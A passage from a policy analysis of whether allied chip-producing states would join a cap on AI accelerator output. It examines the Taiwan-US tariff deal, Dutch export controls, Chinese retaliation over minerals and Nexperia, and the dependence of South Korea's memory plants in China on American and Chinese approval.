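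The import quota rewards companies for continuing to build. A company planning an American fab for 100,000 wafers a year could import 250,000 a year free of the extra tariff during construction, but only 150,000 after the fab opened. To import 250,000 again based on completed capacity alone, it would need American capacity of about 167,000 wafers a year. Taiwan is also trying to extend the exemption to its toolmakers and materials suppliers, according to 聯合新聞網's *龔明鑫：全力爭取半導體供應鏈 納入2.5倍產能豁免清單*. If it succeeds, more companies will have reason to want American fabs to grow.

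The deal changed less than the headline sums suggest. TSMC alone is now investing $265 billion in American factories, according to Reuters' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*, and much of that reflects demand from American customers. Taiwan's government plans to provide its credit guarantees in five phases, and the fund behind the first phase is only $1.25 billion.

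Taiwan's legislature has not ratified either document. The deal's general tariffs lost their legal basis in 2026, so the United States has been rebuilding them under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which covers unfair trade practices. The affected Taiwanese goods have faced a 10 percent tariff since July, and in November US officials proposed 15 percent. Hearings start on 25 January 2027. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said the government would send both documents to the legislature once the American rate was final, according to 聯合新聞網's *301關稅15%不疊加、ART與台積電 政院關鍵問答一次看*. The United States has not yet imposed the wider chip tariffs. In January 2026 Trump put a 25 percent tariff on some AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200, but exempted those for American data centres.

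The proposed 15 percent rate comes from an investigation into whether Taiwan and other countries have too much manufacturing capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026). In Taiwan's case, the rate mainly affects farm products and traditional industrial goods. The United States is complaining about overproduction in Taiwan's other industries while pressing Taiwanese chipmakers to expand. The Commerce Department's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* promises a "massive reshoring" of chip production. To support a cap, Washington would have to abandon that aim and leave Taiwanese companies with expensive American fabs they could not fully use.

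### Would the same pressure work for a cap?

Someone hopeful about a cap could argue that the allies usually give in. The Dutch gave up EUV sales to China, then sales of the best DUV machines, then control over two older models, though ministers had reasons to refuse each time. Taiwan accepted a deal designed to move part of its most important industry abroad. If Washington wanted a cap as much as it wanted these concessions, it could use the same tools.

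The refusals point to a narrower conclusion, which is that the allies give in when they can bear the loss. A company that loses a market can often sell to someone else. If the market provides a share s of its sales, and the company replaces a fraction r of them, its net loss is

L = s × (1 − r).

Huawei provided about 14 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2019. TSMC lost Huawei as a customer in 2020, but its revenue still grew by about a quarter that year because other customers wanted the capacity. In effect, r was greater than 1. Under a binding worldwide cap, r would be close to zero because TSMC could not make up for a smaller order from one customer by producing more for another, though higher prices could offset some of the loss.

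ASML's case allows a rough comparison between past requests and a cap. The percentages leave out any replacement sales.

| Request | Share of ASML's sales at risk | Dutch response |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold one EUV machine, 2018–19 | About 1% | Agreed in about a year |
| License the newest DUV machines, 2022–23 | About 3–4% | Agreed in about four months and enforced the rules after eleven |
| Match US controls under the MATCH Act, 2026 | Up to about 20% | Lobbying against it |
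| Freeze chip output (hypothetical) | About 30–60% | Unknown |

The second row uses ASML's estimate in January 2024 that Dutch and American controls would affect 10 to 15 percent of its sales to China. China had accounted for 29 percent of its equipment sales in 2023. The third row assumes that ASML would lose all its business in China, as Sjoerdsma fears. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. The softer rule on servicing should reduce the loss, and buyers elsewhere might take some of the machines. The last row repeats the earlier estimates for a freeze.

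Dutch resistance has grown with the cost, which fits the second reading better. But three requests to one government are weak evidence, and the requests also differed in tone. Pompeo's was private, while the MATCH Act is a public ultimatum from a foreign legislature, which Dutch politicians might resent whatever the cost. The act could soon provide a better test. If it becomes law in December and Congress keeps the 240-day limit, the Netherlands would have until about August 2027 to adopt matching controls. Adopting them would mean accepting a much larger loss than before, though probably still a smaller one than a freeze would cause.

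A cap would also make American trade threats more believable. At present, the harm that tariffs on AI chips would do to American buyers limits the threat of imposing them, which is presumably why Trump exempted chips for American data centres. If the United States wanted fewer accelerators, it would have less reason to make such exemptions and could more believably threaten to shut its market to a country that exceeded its quota. However, American cloud companies would be among the main losers from a cap, and they would lobby against it in Washington before any ally had to.

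The foreign direct product rule could cover most of the world's accelerators, because nearly all advanced fabs depend on American tools. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 came closer to a quota than any other measure described here. It would have limited how much AI computing power most countries could import. It exempted all four producers as buyers, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply. The rule would have divided chips among customers without limiting the total, but it suggests that American officials could try to ration accelerators through export licences, without asking Taiwan to pass a production law.

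Allies would also ask whether the United States would accept the losses it demanded of them. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. That December, Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 there for a 25 percent share. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, argued that by putting a price on security concerns, the administration was signaling to allies that American principles were negotiable. ASML had given up sales for security reasons, and a Dutch minister could reasonably ask why Nvidia should be allowed to pay a fee and keep selling.

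This complaint is somewhat weaker now. Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 to China, and the defence bill that contains the MATCH Act is also set to block sales of its stronger Blackwell chips there for at least 18 months. American companies would therefore lose business alongside ASML and Tokyo Electron. But because the policy changed so quickly, a government considering a cap would want some assurance that Washington would not later sell exemptions to Nvidia while TSMC's production lines stood idle.

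## How has China punished states that joined chip restrictions?

China has retaliated against all four producers, or companies based in them, at least once since 2010, but seldom because they restricted chips. Its clearest response to the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 was to require export licences for two metals. It has treated Japan much more harshly since late 2025, but because of a remark about Taiwan. Commentators often count all such measures as chip retaliation, so the table sorts them by what prompted them.

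| Chinese measure | What set it off | An answer to chip restrictions? |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to rare-earth shipments to Japan, 2010 | Japan's arrest of a Chinese fishing captain | No |
| Boycotts and tour bans against South Korea, 2016–17 | THAAD, an American missile-defence system | No |
| Licences for gallium and germanium, 2023 | Dutch, Japanese and American chip controls | Probably |
| Ban on selling these metals to the United States, December 2024 | New American chip controls | Yes, but against the United States |
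| Licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | Trump's tariffs | No |
| Wider rare-earth rules, October 2025 | Mainly an American rule on blacklisted companies' subsidiaries | Partly, and mainly against the United States |
| Block on Nexperia's exports, October 2025 | Dutch intervention in a Chinese-owned chipmaker | Partly |
| Measures against Japan since November 2025 | Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan | No |
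| Penalties on Taiwanese firms, 2021–25 | Taiwanese politics and defence | Mostly no |

### Metals and rare earths

On 30 June 2023 the Dutch government published its licensing rules for ASML's immersion machines. Three days later China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from August. China produces nearly all the world's raw gallium and more than half the world's refined germanium. China's commerce ministry said the rules did not target any country, but most observers doubted that the timing was a coincidence.

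Chinese customs recorded almost no exports of gallium or germanium that August, while companies waited for licences. Shipments then resumed, at higher prices for foreign buyers. The Netherlands and Japan kept their chip controls. The licence requirement did little harm to AI chipmakers because processors and memory are made mostly of silicon. Gallium is used mainly in power chips, LEDs and radar, and germanium in optical fibre and infrared lenses.

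China was tougher on the United States. In December 2024 it banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers, which observers widely saw as retaliation for Joe Biden's latest chip controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China suspended the ban after Trump and Xi reached a trade truce in late 2025 and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, but the general licensing rules still apply.

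Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used in products such as magnets and lasers. China has about 70 percent of the world's refining capacity, according to Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026). The export licences it introduced in April 2025 were a response to Trump's tariffs and had little to do with chips. The rules it added that October could have affected chipmakers directly. Officials would have reviewed exports case by case if the rare earths were for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, the most advanced storage memory, or the machines that make them. Some foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths would also have needed a Chinese licence, much as the foreign direct product rule extends American controls abroad.

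Under China's October rare earth rules, TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and ASML could all have needed Beijing's permission for some supplies, even though China's main dispute was with Washington. China paused the rules within weeks as part of the truce. The pause now lasts until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. If the MATCH Act becomes law in December, China could respond by letting the pause expire.

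### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a company based in Nijmegen, makes cheap, simple chips for car parts such as airbags and power steering. It does not make AI accelerators, but its case shows how quickly a dispute over one Dutch company can stop factories on another continent.

The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia in 2019. In December 2024, the United States added Wingtech to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. In September 2025, it extended the restrictions to companies majority-owned by listed firms, including Nexperia, as Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025) explains.

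On 30 September the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked an emergency law that let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (Government of the Netherlands, 2025) cites "serious governance shortcomings" that could cost Europe important technology. The ministry denied acting under foreign pressure. But Dutch officials had told Nexperia that it would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, to get an exemption from the American list, according to court papers described in the BBC's *Battle over Chinese chip maker rocks global car industry*. A Dutch court suspended Zhang in October.

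China responded within days by blocking exports of Nexperia chips. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Germany and Britain, but about 70 percent of its shipments came from an assembly and testing plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Infineon and other rivals made similar chips, but carmakers could not switch quickly because their suppliers often tailor such parts to particular vehicles.

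Honda stopped production at its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October. About 110,000 vehicles in North America were affected, according to a memo to dealers cited in CDG News' *Honda trims profit outlook as tariffs and Nexperia fallout disrupt production* (2025). Honda estimated the cost at ¥150 billion (about $1 billion) and lowered its annual operating profit forecast from ¥700 billion to ¥550 billion, as Jiji Press reports in *Honda Lowers Full-Year Profit Forecast* (2025). Nissan reduced output at two factories, and Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz worried about their supplies, according to Jacobs' *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff*. Much of the known damage therefore fell on Japanese companies, although Japan had no part in the dispute.

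China began to exempt chips for civilian use from the block soon after Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025. Lincoln Daily News' *Dutch government says it's relinquishing control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia* describes the change as part of their trade truce, so the Dutch did not get the block eased by themselves. Nexperia cautioned on 14 November, in its *Update on company developments* (2025), that the exemptions fell short of restoring normal supply. Five days later, Karremans suspended his order. Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) calls this a "constructive step" in response to China's goodwill.

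Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia, although some headlines said it had. The minister's decision did not affect the court's order, according to a correction to *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* (Calatayud and Kirby, 2025). Zhang remained suspended, and an independent administrator kept control of Wingtech's votes.

The company then split in practice. Its Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in late October 2025, so the Chinese unit sought wafers within China. By April 2026 the plant was running at 60 to 70 percent of its original capacity, according to a source quoted in The Standard's *Nexperia's China unit nears fully local production of chips*. In November the unit's chief executive, John Chang, said it had built a local supply chain from design to manufacturing, although it was still moving existing products over (ABC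 Color, *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos*, 2026). The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

*Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, which it accuses of building a rival supply chain. On 11 November 2026 an Amsterdam court let court-appointed officials look for new investors and ordered Wingtech to drop some of its claims in a Chinese lawsuit. Wingtech says it could be fined up to €300 million for disobeying, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no force in China.

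China's block on Nexperia's exports worked quickly because most of the company's chips passed through a Chinese plant. A similar block would affect AI accelerators less, since TSMC packages most of them in Taiwan. But governments considering a cap would have to consider everything they buy from China, because Beijing could retaliate through car parts as easily as through chips.

### The earlier quarrels with Japan and South Korea

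In September 2010, Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with its coastguard boats near islands both countries claim. Traders soon reported that rare-earth shipments from China to Japan had stopped, but the Chinese government denied ordering a halt. Japan released the captain that month, and shipments recovered by the end of the year. China had also cancelled official talks and detained four Japanese citizens, so it is hard to say how much the stoppage influenced his release. Japan responded to the episode by building stockpiles and investing in Lynas, an Australian rare-earth producer.

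China's pressure on South Korea over THAAD lasted longer. Seoul agreed in 2016 to host the missile-defence system as protection against North Korea, but Beijing feared its radar could see into China. Chinese authorities closed most of the Chinese supermarkets run by Lotte, the South Korean group that had provided land for the battery. Travel agents in China stopped selling group tours to South Korea, and Chinese visits fell by almost half in 2017. Seoul kept the battery but said in October 2017 that it was not considering adding more, joining an American missile-defence network or forming a military alliance with the United States and Japan.

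China kept buying South Korean memory chips throughout the dispute because its own factories needed them. The Hyundai Research Institute estimated in 2017 that the dispute could cost South Korea 8.5 trillion won that year. That is less than 5 percent of the operating profit that SK Hynix and Samsung's chip division made in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Another boycott on this scale would hurt shops and hotels, but South Korea could lose far more from a cap.

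### What a year of pressure has done to Japan

On 7 November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that Japan could respond militarily to a Chinese move against Taiwan that threatened Japan's survival. China demanded a retraction, advised its citizens not to visit Japan and again stopped buying Japanese seafood. In January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military or for purposes that could strengthen it, according to Hindustan Times' *How Japan PM's Taiwan remarks sparked a year-long rift with China*. By June, 40 Japanese organisations could no longer receive such goods and another 40 faced closer checks, according to Anli Partners' *Compliance For Exports Of Dual-Use Items To Japan* (2026).

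China's foreign ministry says its rare-earth export controls on Japan are meant to prevent the country's "remilitarization", according to Global Times' *Rare-earth export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization' nuclear ambitions*. The ministry does not cite chip policy as a reason, although some of the materials matter to chipmakers.

The effects have been uneven. The figures below come from Nippon.com's *日中経済関係の現在* (2026), which uses Japanese tourism and customs data.

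| Japan's links with China | January–September 2025 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese visitors | 7.5 million | 3.3 million |
| Exports to China | ¥13.6 trillion | ¥15.8 trillion |
| Imports from China | ¥19.4 trillion | ¥22.8 trillion |
| Imports of rare-earth metals | 4,189 tonnes | 3,704 tonnes |
| Imports of yttrium oxide | 1,011 tonnes | 215 tonnes |
| Imports of permanent magnets | 2,842 tonnes | 3,358 tonnes |

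Overall trade grew, and Japanese companies bought more Chinese magnets. Other suppliers sold Japan 50 percent more rare-earth metals, so China's calculated share fell from 66 to 53 percent. Yttrium oxide, which toolmakers use to coat the inside of etching machines against corrosion, was much harder to replace. Other suppliers provided only 14 extra tonnes.

The price of Chinese yttrium oxide rose 60-fold, so Japanese buyers paid nearly 13 times as much in total for about a fifth of the quantity. Chinese sellers profited from the shortage, although the officials who refuse licences presumably have aims beyond sales. Japan has asked the United States to help persuade China to relax its controls, according to a Financial Times report cited by Global Times.

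Chinese export data make the restrictions look tighter than Japanese import data do. Chinese customs recorded no shipments to Japan of gallium, dysprosium, terbium or yttrium in June 2026. Nippon.com found a similar gap between the two countries' rare-earth figures in 2011, which suggests that some supplies reached Japan by other routes. In Nippon.com's view, China wants to pressure Japan without losing it as a customer.

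Takaichi has not withdrawn her remarks. She and Xi shook hands in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 but held no talks, and the controls remain. Japan's government plans to use state stockpiles and find other suppliers, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Biz Community Working to Ease Tokyo-Beijing Tensions*.

### Taiwan's companies and the military threat

Chinese officials have often punished Taiwanese businesses for their owners' politics. In 2021 they fined subsidiaries of the Far Eastern Group, a conglomerate that had donated to DPP politicians. In 2023 they opened tax and land-use investigations into Foxconn, which assembles iPhones and AI servers, while its founder was running for president. After US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taipei in August 2022, China stopped buying many Taiwanese foods but kept buying chips.

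The closest case to retaliation over chip restrictions came in July 2025, when China banned exports of dual-use goods to eight Taiwanese organisations, including the aircraft maker AIDC. Taiwan had blacklisted Huawei and SMIC a month earlier. The eight organisations worked on defence and none was a major chipmaker, which suggests that the ban was not a response to the blacklist, despite its timing.

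Taiwan is the only one of the four that China threatens to take by force. China held large military exercises around the island after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited in August 2022, and again after President Lai Ching-te took office in May 2024. Taiwan imports more than 95 percent of its energy, so even a partial blockade could shut its fabs. None of the exercises appears to have been a response to a decision about chips, but Taiwan's government would find it hard to ignore the possibility that such a decision could lead to exercises or a blockade.

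### Who is most exposed?

| | Minerals | Sales in China | Plants in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Mostly indirect, through imported materials and machines | About a tenth of TSMC's revenue in 2024 | TSMC fabs using older processes, and many electronics factories |
| South Korea | High for rare earths and battery materials | About a fifth of the country's exports in 2024 | Large Samsung and SK Hynix memory plants |
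| Japan | High, especially for yttrium | About 40% of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2025 | Many, including car factories |
| Netherlands | Mostly through parts in ASML's machines | Up to about 20% of ASML's sales | Few belonging to ASML |

Japan is the most clearly vulnerable to a cutoff of Chinese minerals, though it has had since 2010 to prepare. South Korea's chip plants in China are harder to protect than mineral supplies, because a company can buy yttrium elsewhere but cannot move a fab. The Netherlands has less at stake inside China, but if ASML lost its sales there, that would come on top of the orders it would lose under a freeze.

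### How China's position changes the choice

Suppose Chinese retaliation would cost a government H. The chance of retaliation is p if the government joins a cap and q if it refuses. Fear of China then makes joining more attractive by

(q − p) × H.

As an example with invented figures, suppose H is 10 and the government loses 3 from the cap itself, ignoring any benefit from safer AI. If China is a party to the cap, p might be zero and q 0.5. The government would lose 3 by joining and 5 by refusing, so it joins. If China is outside the cap and resents it, p might be 0.4 and q zero. The government would lose 7 by joining and nothing by refusing, so it refuses the same cap.

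### If China is a party

If China had signed the agreement itself, it would have no reason to punish the four for joining, but it might punish them for refusing. The THAAD dispute and the present pressure on Japan are the best guides to how. In both, Beijing wanted a government to give up a security policy that Beijing considered dangerous. South Korea gave assurances but kept its missile battery, and Japan has so far conceded nothing. A government could therefore probably withstand this kind of pressure for a year or more.

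A cap backed by both the United States and China would be harder to refuse. Japan could ask Washington for help with yttrium, and the Netherlands benefited from a truce that Trump negotiated. Neither could expect such help if the United States also wanted the cap.

China would also have less reason to spare the chip industry than in earlier disputes, when it kept buying Korean and Taiwanese chips because it needed them. Under a cap, it would want the four to make fewer accelerators, and withholding materials from their fabs could help achieve that. It would still need their phone and car chips, which often depend on the same materials, so it would have to restrict supplies carefully. If China obtained a cap this way, the four would be acquiescing to it, and they would have a strong reason to find other suppliers and leave the cap.

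### If China stays outside

A cap that only the United States and its partners agreed to could suit China. Suppose factories elsewhere make nine million accelerators a year and Chinese factories make one million equally powerful ones, or 10 percent of the total. If the cap cut output elsewhere to six million, China's share would rise to 14 percent, and if Chinese factories then doubled their output, it would reach 25 percent. China would lose few imports, since American controls already deny it the best accelerators, and its phone makers might pay less for memory. Beijing might well not object.

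But supporters of the cap would probably reject that result and want tighter limits on the machines, parts and memory that China uses to make its own accelerators. The gallium and germanium licences and the October 2025 rare-earth rules are the most relevant precedents for such limits, because both followed attempts to restrict China's access to technology. The Nexperia case would also matter if a government took control of a Chinese-owned company to enforce the cap.

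The Netherlands and Japan accepted the risk of retaliation in 2023, and China's response did them little harm. The Chinese rare-earth rules now on hold could do much more. A Dutch minister would therefore have two reasons to object to a cap that excluded China: it could bring retaliation against Dutch companies, and it could let Chinese factories make the chips that others had given up.

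## How do South Korea's memory plants in China affect its choice?

Samsung and SK Hynix make a large part of their ordinary memory in three Chinese cities, mostly with imported machines. A cap on AI accelerators would not directly restrict these plants, because they do not make HBM. But they depend on American licences for tools and on Chinese officials for nearly everything else, so both governments can use the plants to pressure Seoul.

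### What the plants make

| Plant | Owner | Product | Process | Share of the owner's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an | Samsung | NAND | About 200 layers, moving to 286 | About 40% of its NAND |
| Wuxi | SK Hynix | Ordinary DRAM | Conventional processes | About 40% of its DRAM |
| Dalian | SK Hynix | NAND | 192 layers, moving to 240 or more | About 30% of its NAND |

The shares come from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix pour fresh investment into aging China factories*, and the layer counts from The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*. NAND memory keeps data when the power is off, and extra layers let a chip store more at a lower cost. The Wuxi plant cannot easily move to the newest DRAM processes because they need EUV machines, which ASML is not allowed to ship to China. Samsung and SK hynix are adopting those processes for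 their next HBM.

American controls have not made the plants less important. An SK Hynix executive told Korea JoongAng Daily that China's share of the company's production was largely unchanged. The AI boom has raised older DRAM and NAND prices faster than HBM prices. SK Hynix invested more than 1 trillion won (about $750 million) in Wuxi and Dalian in 2025. Samsung does not expect a meaningful increase in its wafer capacity before 2028, so neither company could quickly replace what it makes in China.

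The plants also depend on demand from AI more than their products suggest. Storage drives for businesses, which data centres buy in large numbers, used 48 percent of the world's NAND output by capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to Global Times' *AI memory crunch has a surprisingly simple fix*.

### How many Korean chips go to China?

Mainland China and Hong Kong bought between about a quarter and a half of South Korea's chip exports in October 2026. *South Korea's exports to China surge 133.6% in October* (Zhang, 2026) reports chip sales of $14.8 billion to the mainland in the first 25 days of the month. That is 26 percent of South Korea's $56.4 billion in chip exports for the full month, and it is a lower limit because it leaves out the last six days and Hong Kong. *South Korea's ICT exports to Chinese mainland, HK jump 213.1% in Oct* (Global Times, 2026) reports sales of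 $27.2 billion to the mainland and Hong Kong for all information and communications technology. Since that total includes chips, the two markets bought at most 48 percent of South Korea's chip exports.

China buys more of South Korea's goods than the United States does, but export figures by destination understate how much South Korea depends on American AI spending, because they don't show whose spending paid for a chip. According to a Bank of Korea study described by Im (2026) in *Korea's chip exposure to US tech giants deepens*, South Korea's exports seem to be spreading across more countries while depending increasingly on American technology giants. Taiwan, for instance, often connects Korean memory makers to American buyers. The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026) reports that four memory-related products, including HBM and DRAM,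 produced about 77 percent of the growth in total exports between 2023 and the year to June 2026.

### From an open waiver to a yearly licence

The United States' "validated end-user" programme, created in 2007, lets suppliers ship controlled American goods to approved plants in China or India under one general authorisation instead of a separate licence for each shipment. The Korean-owned plants already had this status by October 2023, when the Biden administration expanded it to cover most of the American tools, software and technology they needed. In return, the companies had to use the goods only for civilian purposes, get American approval of their customers, protect the technology and keep detailed records, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023).

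The expanded waivers had no end date, which mattered because a chip plant constantly needs spare parts and chemicals as well as new machines. Hawkins and Lee (2025) report in *U.S. pulls TSMC's waiver for China shipments of chip supplies* that getting the waivers had been a top priority for the chipmakers and their governments. TSMC had a similar waiver for its Nanjing plant but had less to lose, because the plant provided only about 3 percent of TSMC's capacity.

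The Trump administration announced in August 2025 that it would end the waivers on 31 December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) called them a "loophole" that American companies with Chinese fabs did not have. The bureau planned to license goods for running the existing plants, but not for expanding them or upgrading their technology. China's commerce ministry opposed the decision and promised "necessary measures" to protect its companies.

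The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) estimates that the change would require 1,000 extra licence applications a year, taking 495 hours in total. That is about half an hour each, so the paperwork would be a small burden on Samsung and SK Hynix. The bigger problem is uncertainty, since an American official can now delay or refuse goods that a plant needs.

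Washington then replaced the individual applications with annual licences that limit quantities. It approved the first ones for 2026, according to Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China*. As of early November 2026, SK Hynix was still negotiating its licence for 2027.

The ban on upgrades is less strict than it sounds. Samsung plans to make 40,000 wafers of 286-layer NAND a month in Xi'an by December 2027. The company says the project follows American rules and adds no capacity. A person familiar with SK Hynix's plans told The Straits Times that the company had permission to make chips with up to 240 layers in Dalian. American officials seem to have some discretion over what counts as an upgrade, which gives them something to bargain with.

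SK Hynix is bargaining with the US government for permission to install American tools in an empty cleanroom in Dalian. It argues that this would not be an expansion because the building already exists. The extra income would help pay for two memory plants that its American subsidiary, Solidigm, is considering in New York at a cost of about $45 billion. Solidigm's executives have met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times since August, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), but the department has neither approved nor formally refused the tools. The Treasury would also have to waive restrictions on American investment in China.

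### What a cap on HBM would do to ordinary memory

HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same wafers. Micron said in 2024 that its HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, needed about three times as many wafers as ordinary DDR5 memory for the same number of bits. HBM chips are larger, partly because they need room for vertical wiring, and one faulty layer can spoil a whole stack. Giving up one bit of HBM therefore frees enough wafer space for about three bits of ordinary memory.

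Suppose SK Hynix processes 100 units of DRAM wafers, 40 of them in Wuxi, and uses 25 of those it processes in South Korea for HBM. The 25 is invented, and the 40 is Wuxi's share of output, used here as its share of wafers.

| Case | HBM in South Korea | Ordinary DRAM in South Korea | Ordinary DRAM in Wuxi | Increase in ordinary DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 25 | 35 | 40 | None |
| HBM cut by a fifth | 20 | 40 | 40 | 7% |
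| HBM cut by half | 12.5 | 47.5 | 40 | 17% |
| HBM halted | 0 | 60 | 40 | 33% |

If HBM uses a share h of the wafers and a cap cuts HBM output by a fraction c, output of ordinary memory can rise by a fraction ch / (1 − h). A freeze would free no wafers at first, but the company could later make ordinary memory on wafers that would otherwise have gone to HBM.

The companies could make this change fairly quickly. They have already moved some Korean lines from HBM back to ordinary DRAM, because its price has risen so much. The extra chips could go into phones, PCs and ordinary servers. The two NAND plants would gain no capacity, because NAND needs different production lines.

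Finding buyers would be harder than making the chips. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together had 87 percent of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Global Times' *China's chip rise reshapes ties with South Korea amid competition and interdependence*. If all three made ordinary DRAM on the wafers freed by a one-fifth cut, the world's supply of it would rise by around 6 percent. Goldman Sachs expects the DRAM shortage to shrink from 5.1 percent to 1.2 percent in 2028, so the extra supply could create a surplus. China's largest DRAM maker, CXMT, could add to that surplus by raising its capacity from about 320,000 to 420,000 wafers a month in 2027.

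A cap could therefore lower the price of the Wuxi plant's chips without limiting how many it makes. The Xi'an and Dalian plants would also earn less if data centres bought fewer storage drives.

The cap might even reach Wuxi directly. Some accelerators use ordinary memory instead of HBM, such as Qualcomm's AI200, announced in 2025, which uses a type of DRAM found in phones. If designers responded to an HBM quota by making more chips like this, governments might have to track ordinary memory too. South Korea would then be asking for inspections in Wuxi, which would require Beijing's agreement.

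### How Washington and Beijing can use the plants

Washington can pressure the plants just by letting a licence expire. The plants rely heavily on etching machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research, and these machines need American parts and servicing. Samsung and SK Hynix have reportedly tested Chinese tools as an alternative, though both deny testing that breaks American rules. Washington can also threaten tariffs on Korean memory, as it is already doing to get more factories built in the United States.

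Korean companies tend to follow American export rules quickly. After the new controls on advanced chips in November 2026, Samsung stopped some shipments to Chinese customers while it waited for licences, according to a Financial Times report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

Beijing controls the electricity, land, permits and customs checks that the plants depend on. It can also attach conditions to business deals. When China's market regulator approved SK Hynix's purchase of Intel's NAND business in 2021, it required the company to keep increasing its output of certain data-centre drives for five years. That requirement was still in force when, in 2025, an American regulator began refusing to license more capacity at the plant that makes the drives.

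Chinese state media present Beijing as the better partner. Global Times' *Why resisting US pressure matters for South Korean chipmakers* argues that Samsung and SK Hynix should reject American demands that damage their worldwide business. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, thinks Beijing is exploiting a real grievance, because the United States wants Korean companies to invest while imposing heavy costs on them.

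Neither government could close the plants without hurting its own companies. SK Hynix had 25 percent of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter, so a plant making 40 percent of its DRAM accounts for very roughly a tenth of world supply. Closing it would raise prices for both American cloud companies and Chinese phone makers. Closing the Dalian plant would hurt Solidigm, which has its headquarters in California and depends on Dalian for its NAND chips.

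Closing Wuxi would hurt American buyers less under a cap, because they would need less memory and Korean production lines freed by the cap could replace part of Wuxi's output. China is also becoming less dependent on the Korean plants. The Chinese company YMTC had 38.5 percent of China's NAND market in the second quarter, up from 28 percent for all of 2025.

### Reluctant to choose, but perhaps ready to sign

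South Korea might avoid any agreement that Washington or Beijing opposes, and a 2023 dispute over Micron supports that view. China barred operators of important infrastructure from buying Micron's chips, and American officials had reportedly asked Seoul to discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from taking over the lost sales. A South Korean vice-minister left the decision to the companies, so his government avoided openly taking a side.

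But South Korea has sometimes acted against China's wishes. It kept the THAAD missile-defence battery despite China's boycott, and it joined Pax Silica in 2025. Chinese opposition would probably lead Seoul to delay, ask for changes or limit its role in a cap, but not necessarily to refuse. American opposition would be much harder to ignore, because Washington controls the plants' licences, helps defend South Korea and has influence over its most important AI customers. South Korea would be very unlikely to join a cap that China supported and the United States opposed.

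If the United States and China both supported a cap, South Korea would risk much more by refusing. Washington could let the licences lapse, and Beijing would have little reason to help the plants find other tools. In the illustration, cutting HBM by a fifth moves 5 units of wafers to another product, while closing Wuxi takes 40 out of use. South Korea would therefore have good reason to sign, even if lower memory prices made the cap more expensive than the table suggests. It could also ask Washington to restore the old open-ended waivers, which would cost the American treasury almost nothing.

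A glut of ordinary memory would make the plants less useful for securing a halt, because the Wuxi plant would earn less and Seoul would have less reason to make sacrifices for it.

The plants probably do more to make South Korea accept a mild cap that both Washington and Beijing want than to keep it out of one that only Washington wants. In either case South Korea would mostly be giving in to pressure, and that pressure could weaken over time. SK Hynix says it has no plans to expand in China beyond its existing base, and Samsung says it plans no significant investment there, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korean manufacturers redraw China playbook as U.S. pressure escalates*. Both companies are building fabs in South Korea and looking at sites elsewhere. Once those fabs open, a government that had signed mainly to protect the plants in Wuxi and Xi'an would have less reason to keep its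 promise.

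## What happened when Japan accepted output restraint in 1986?

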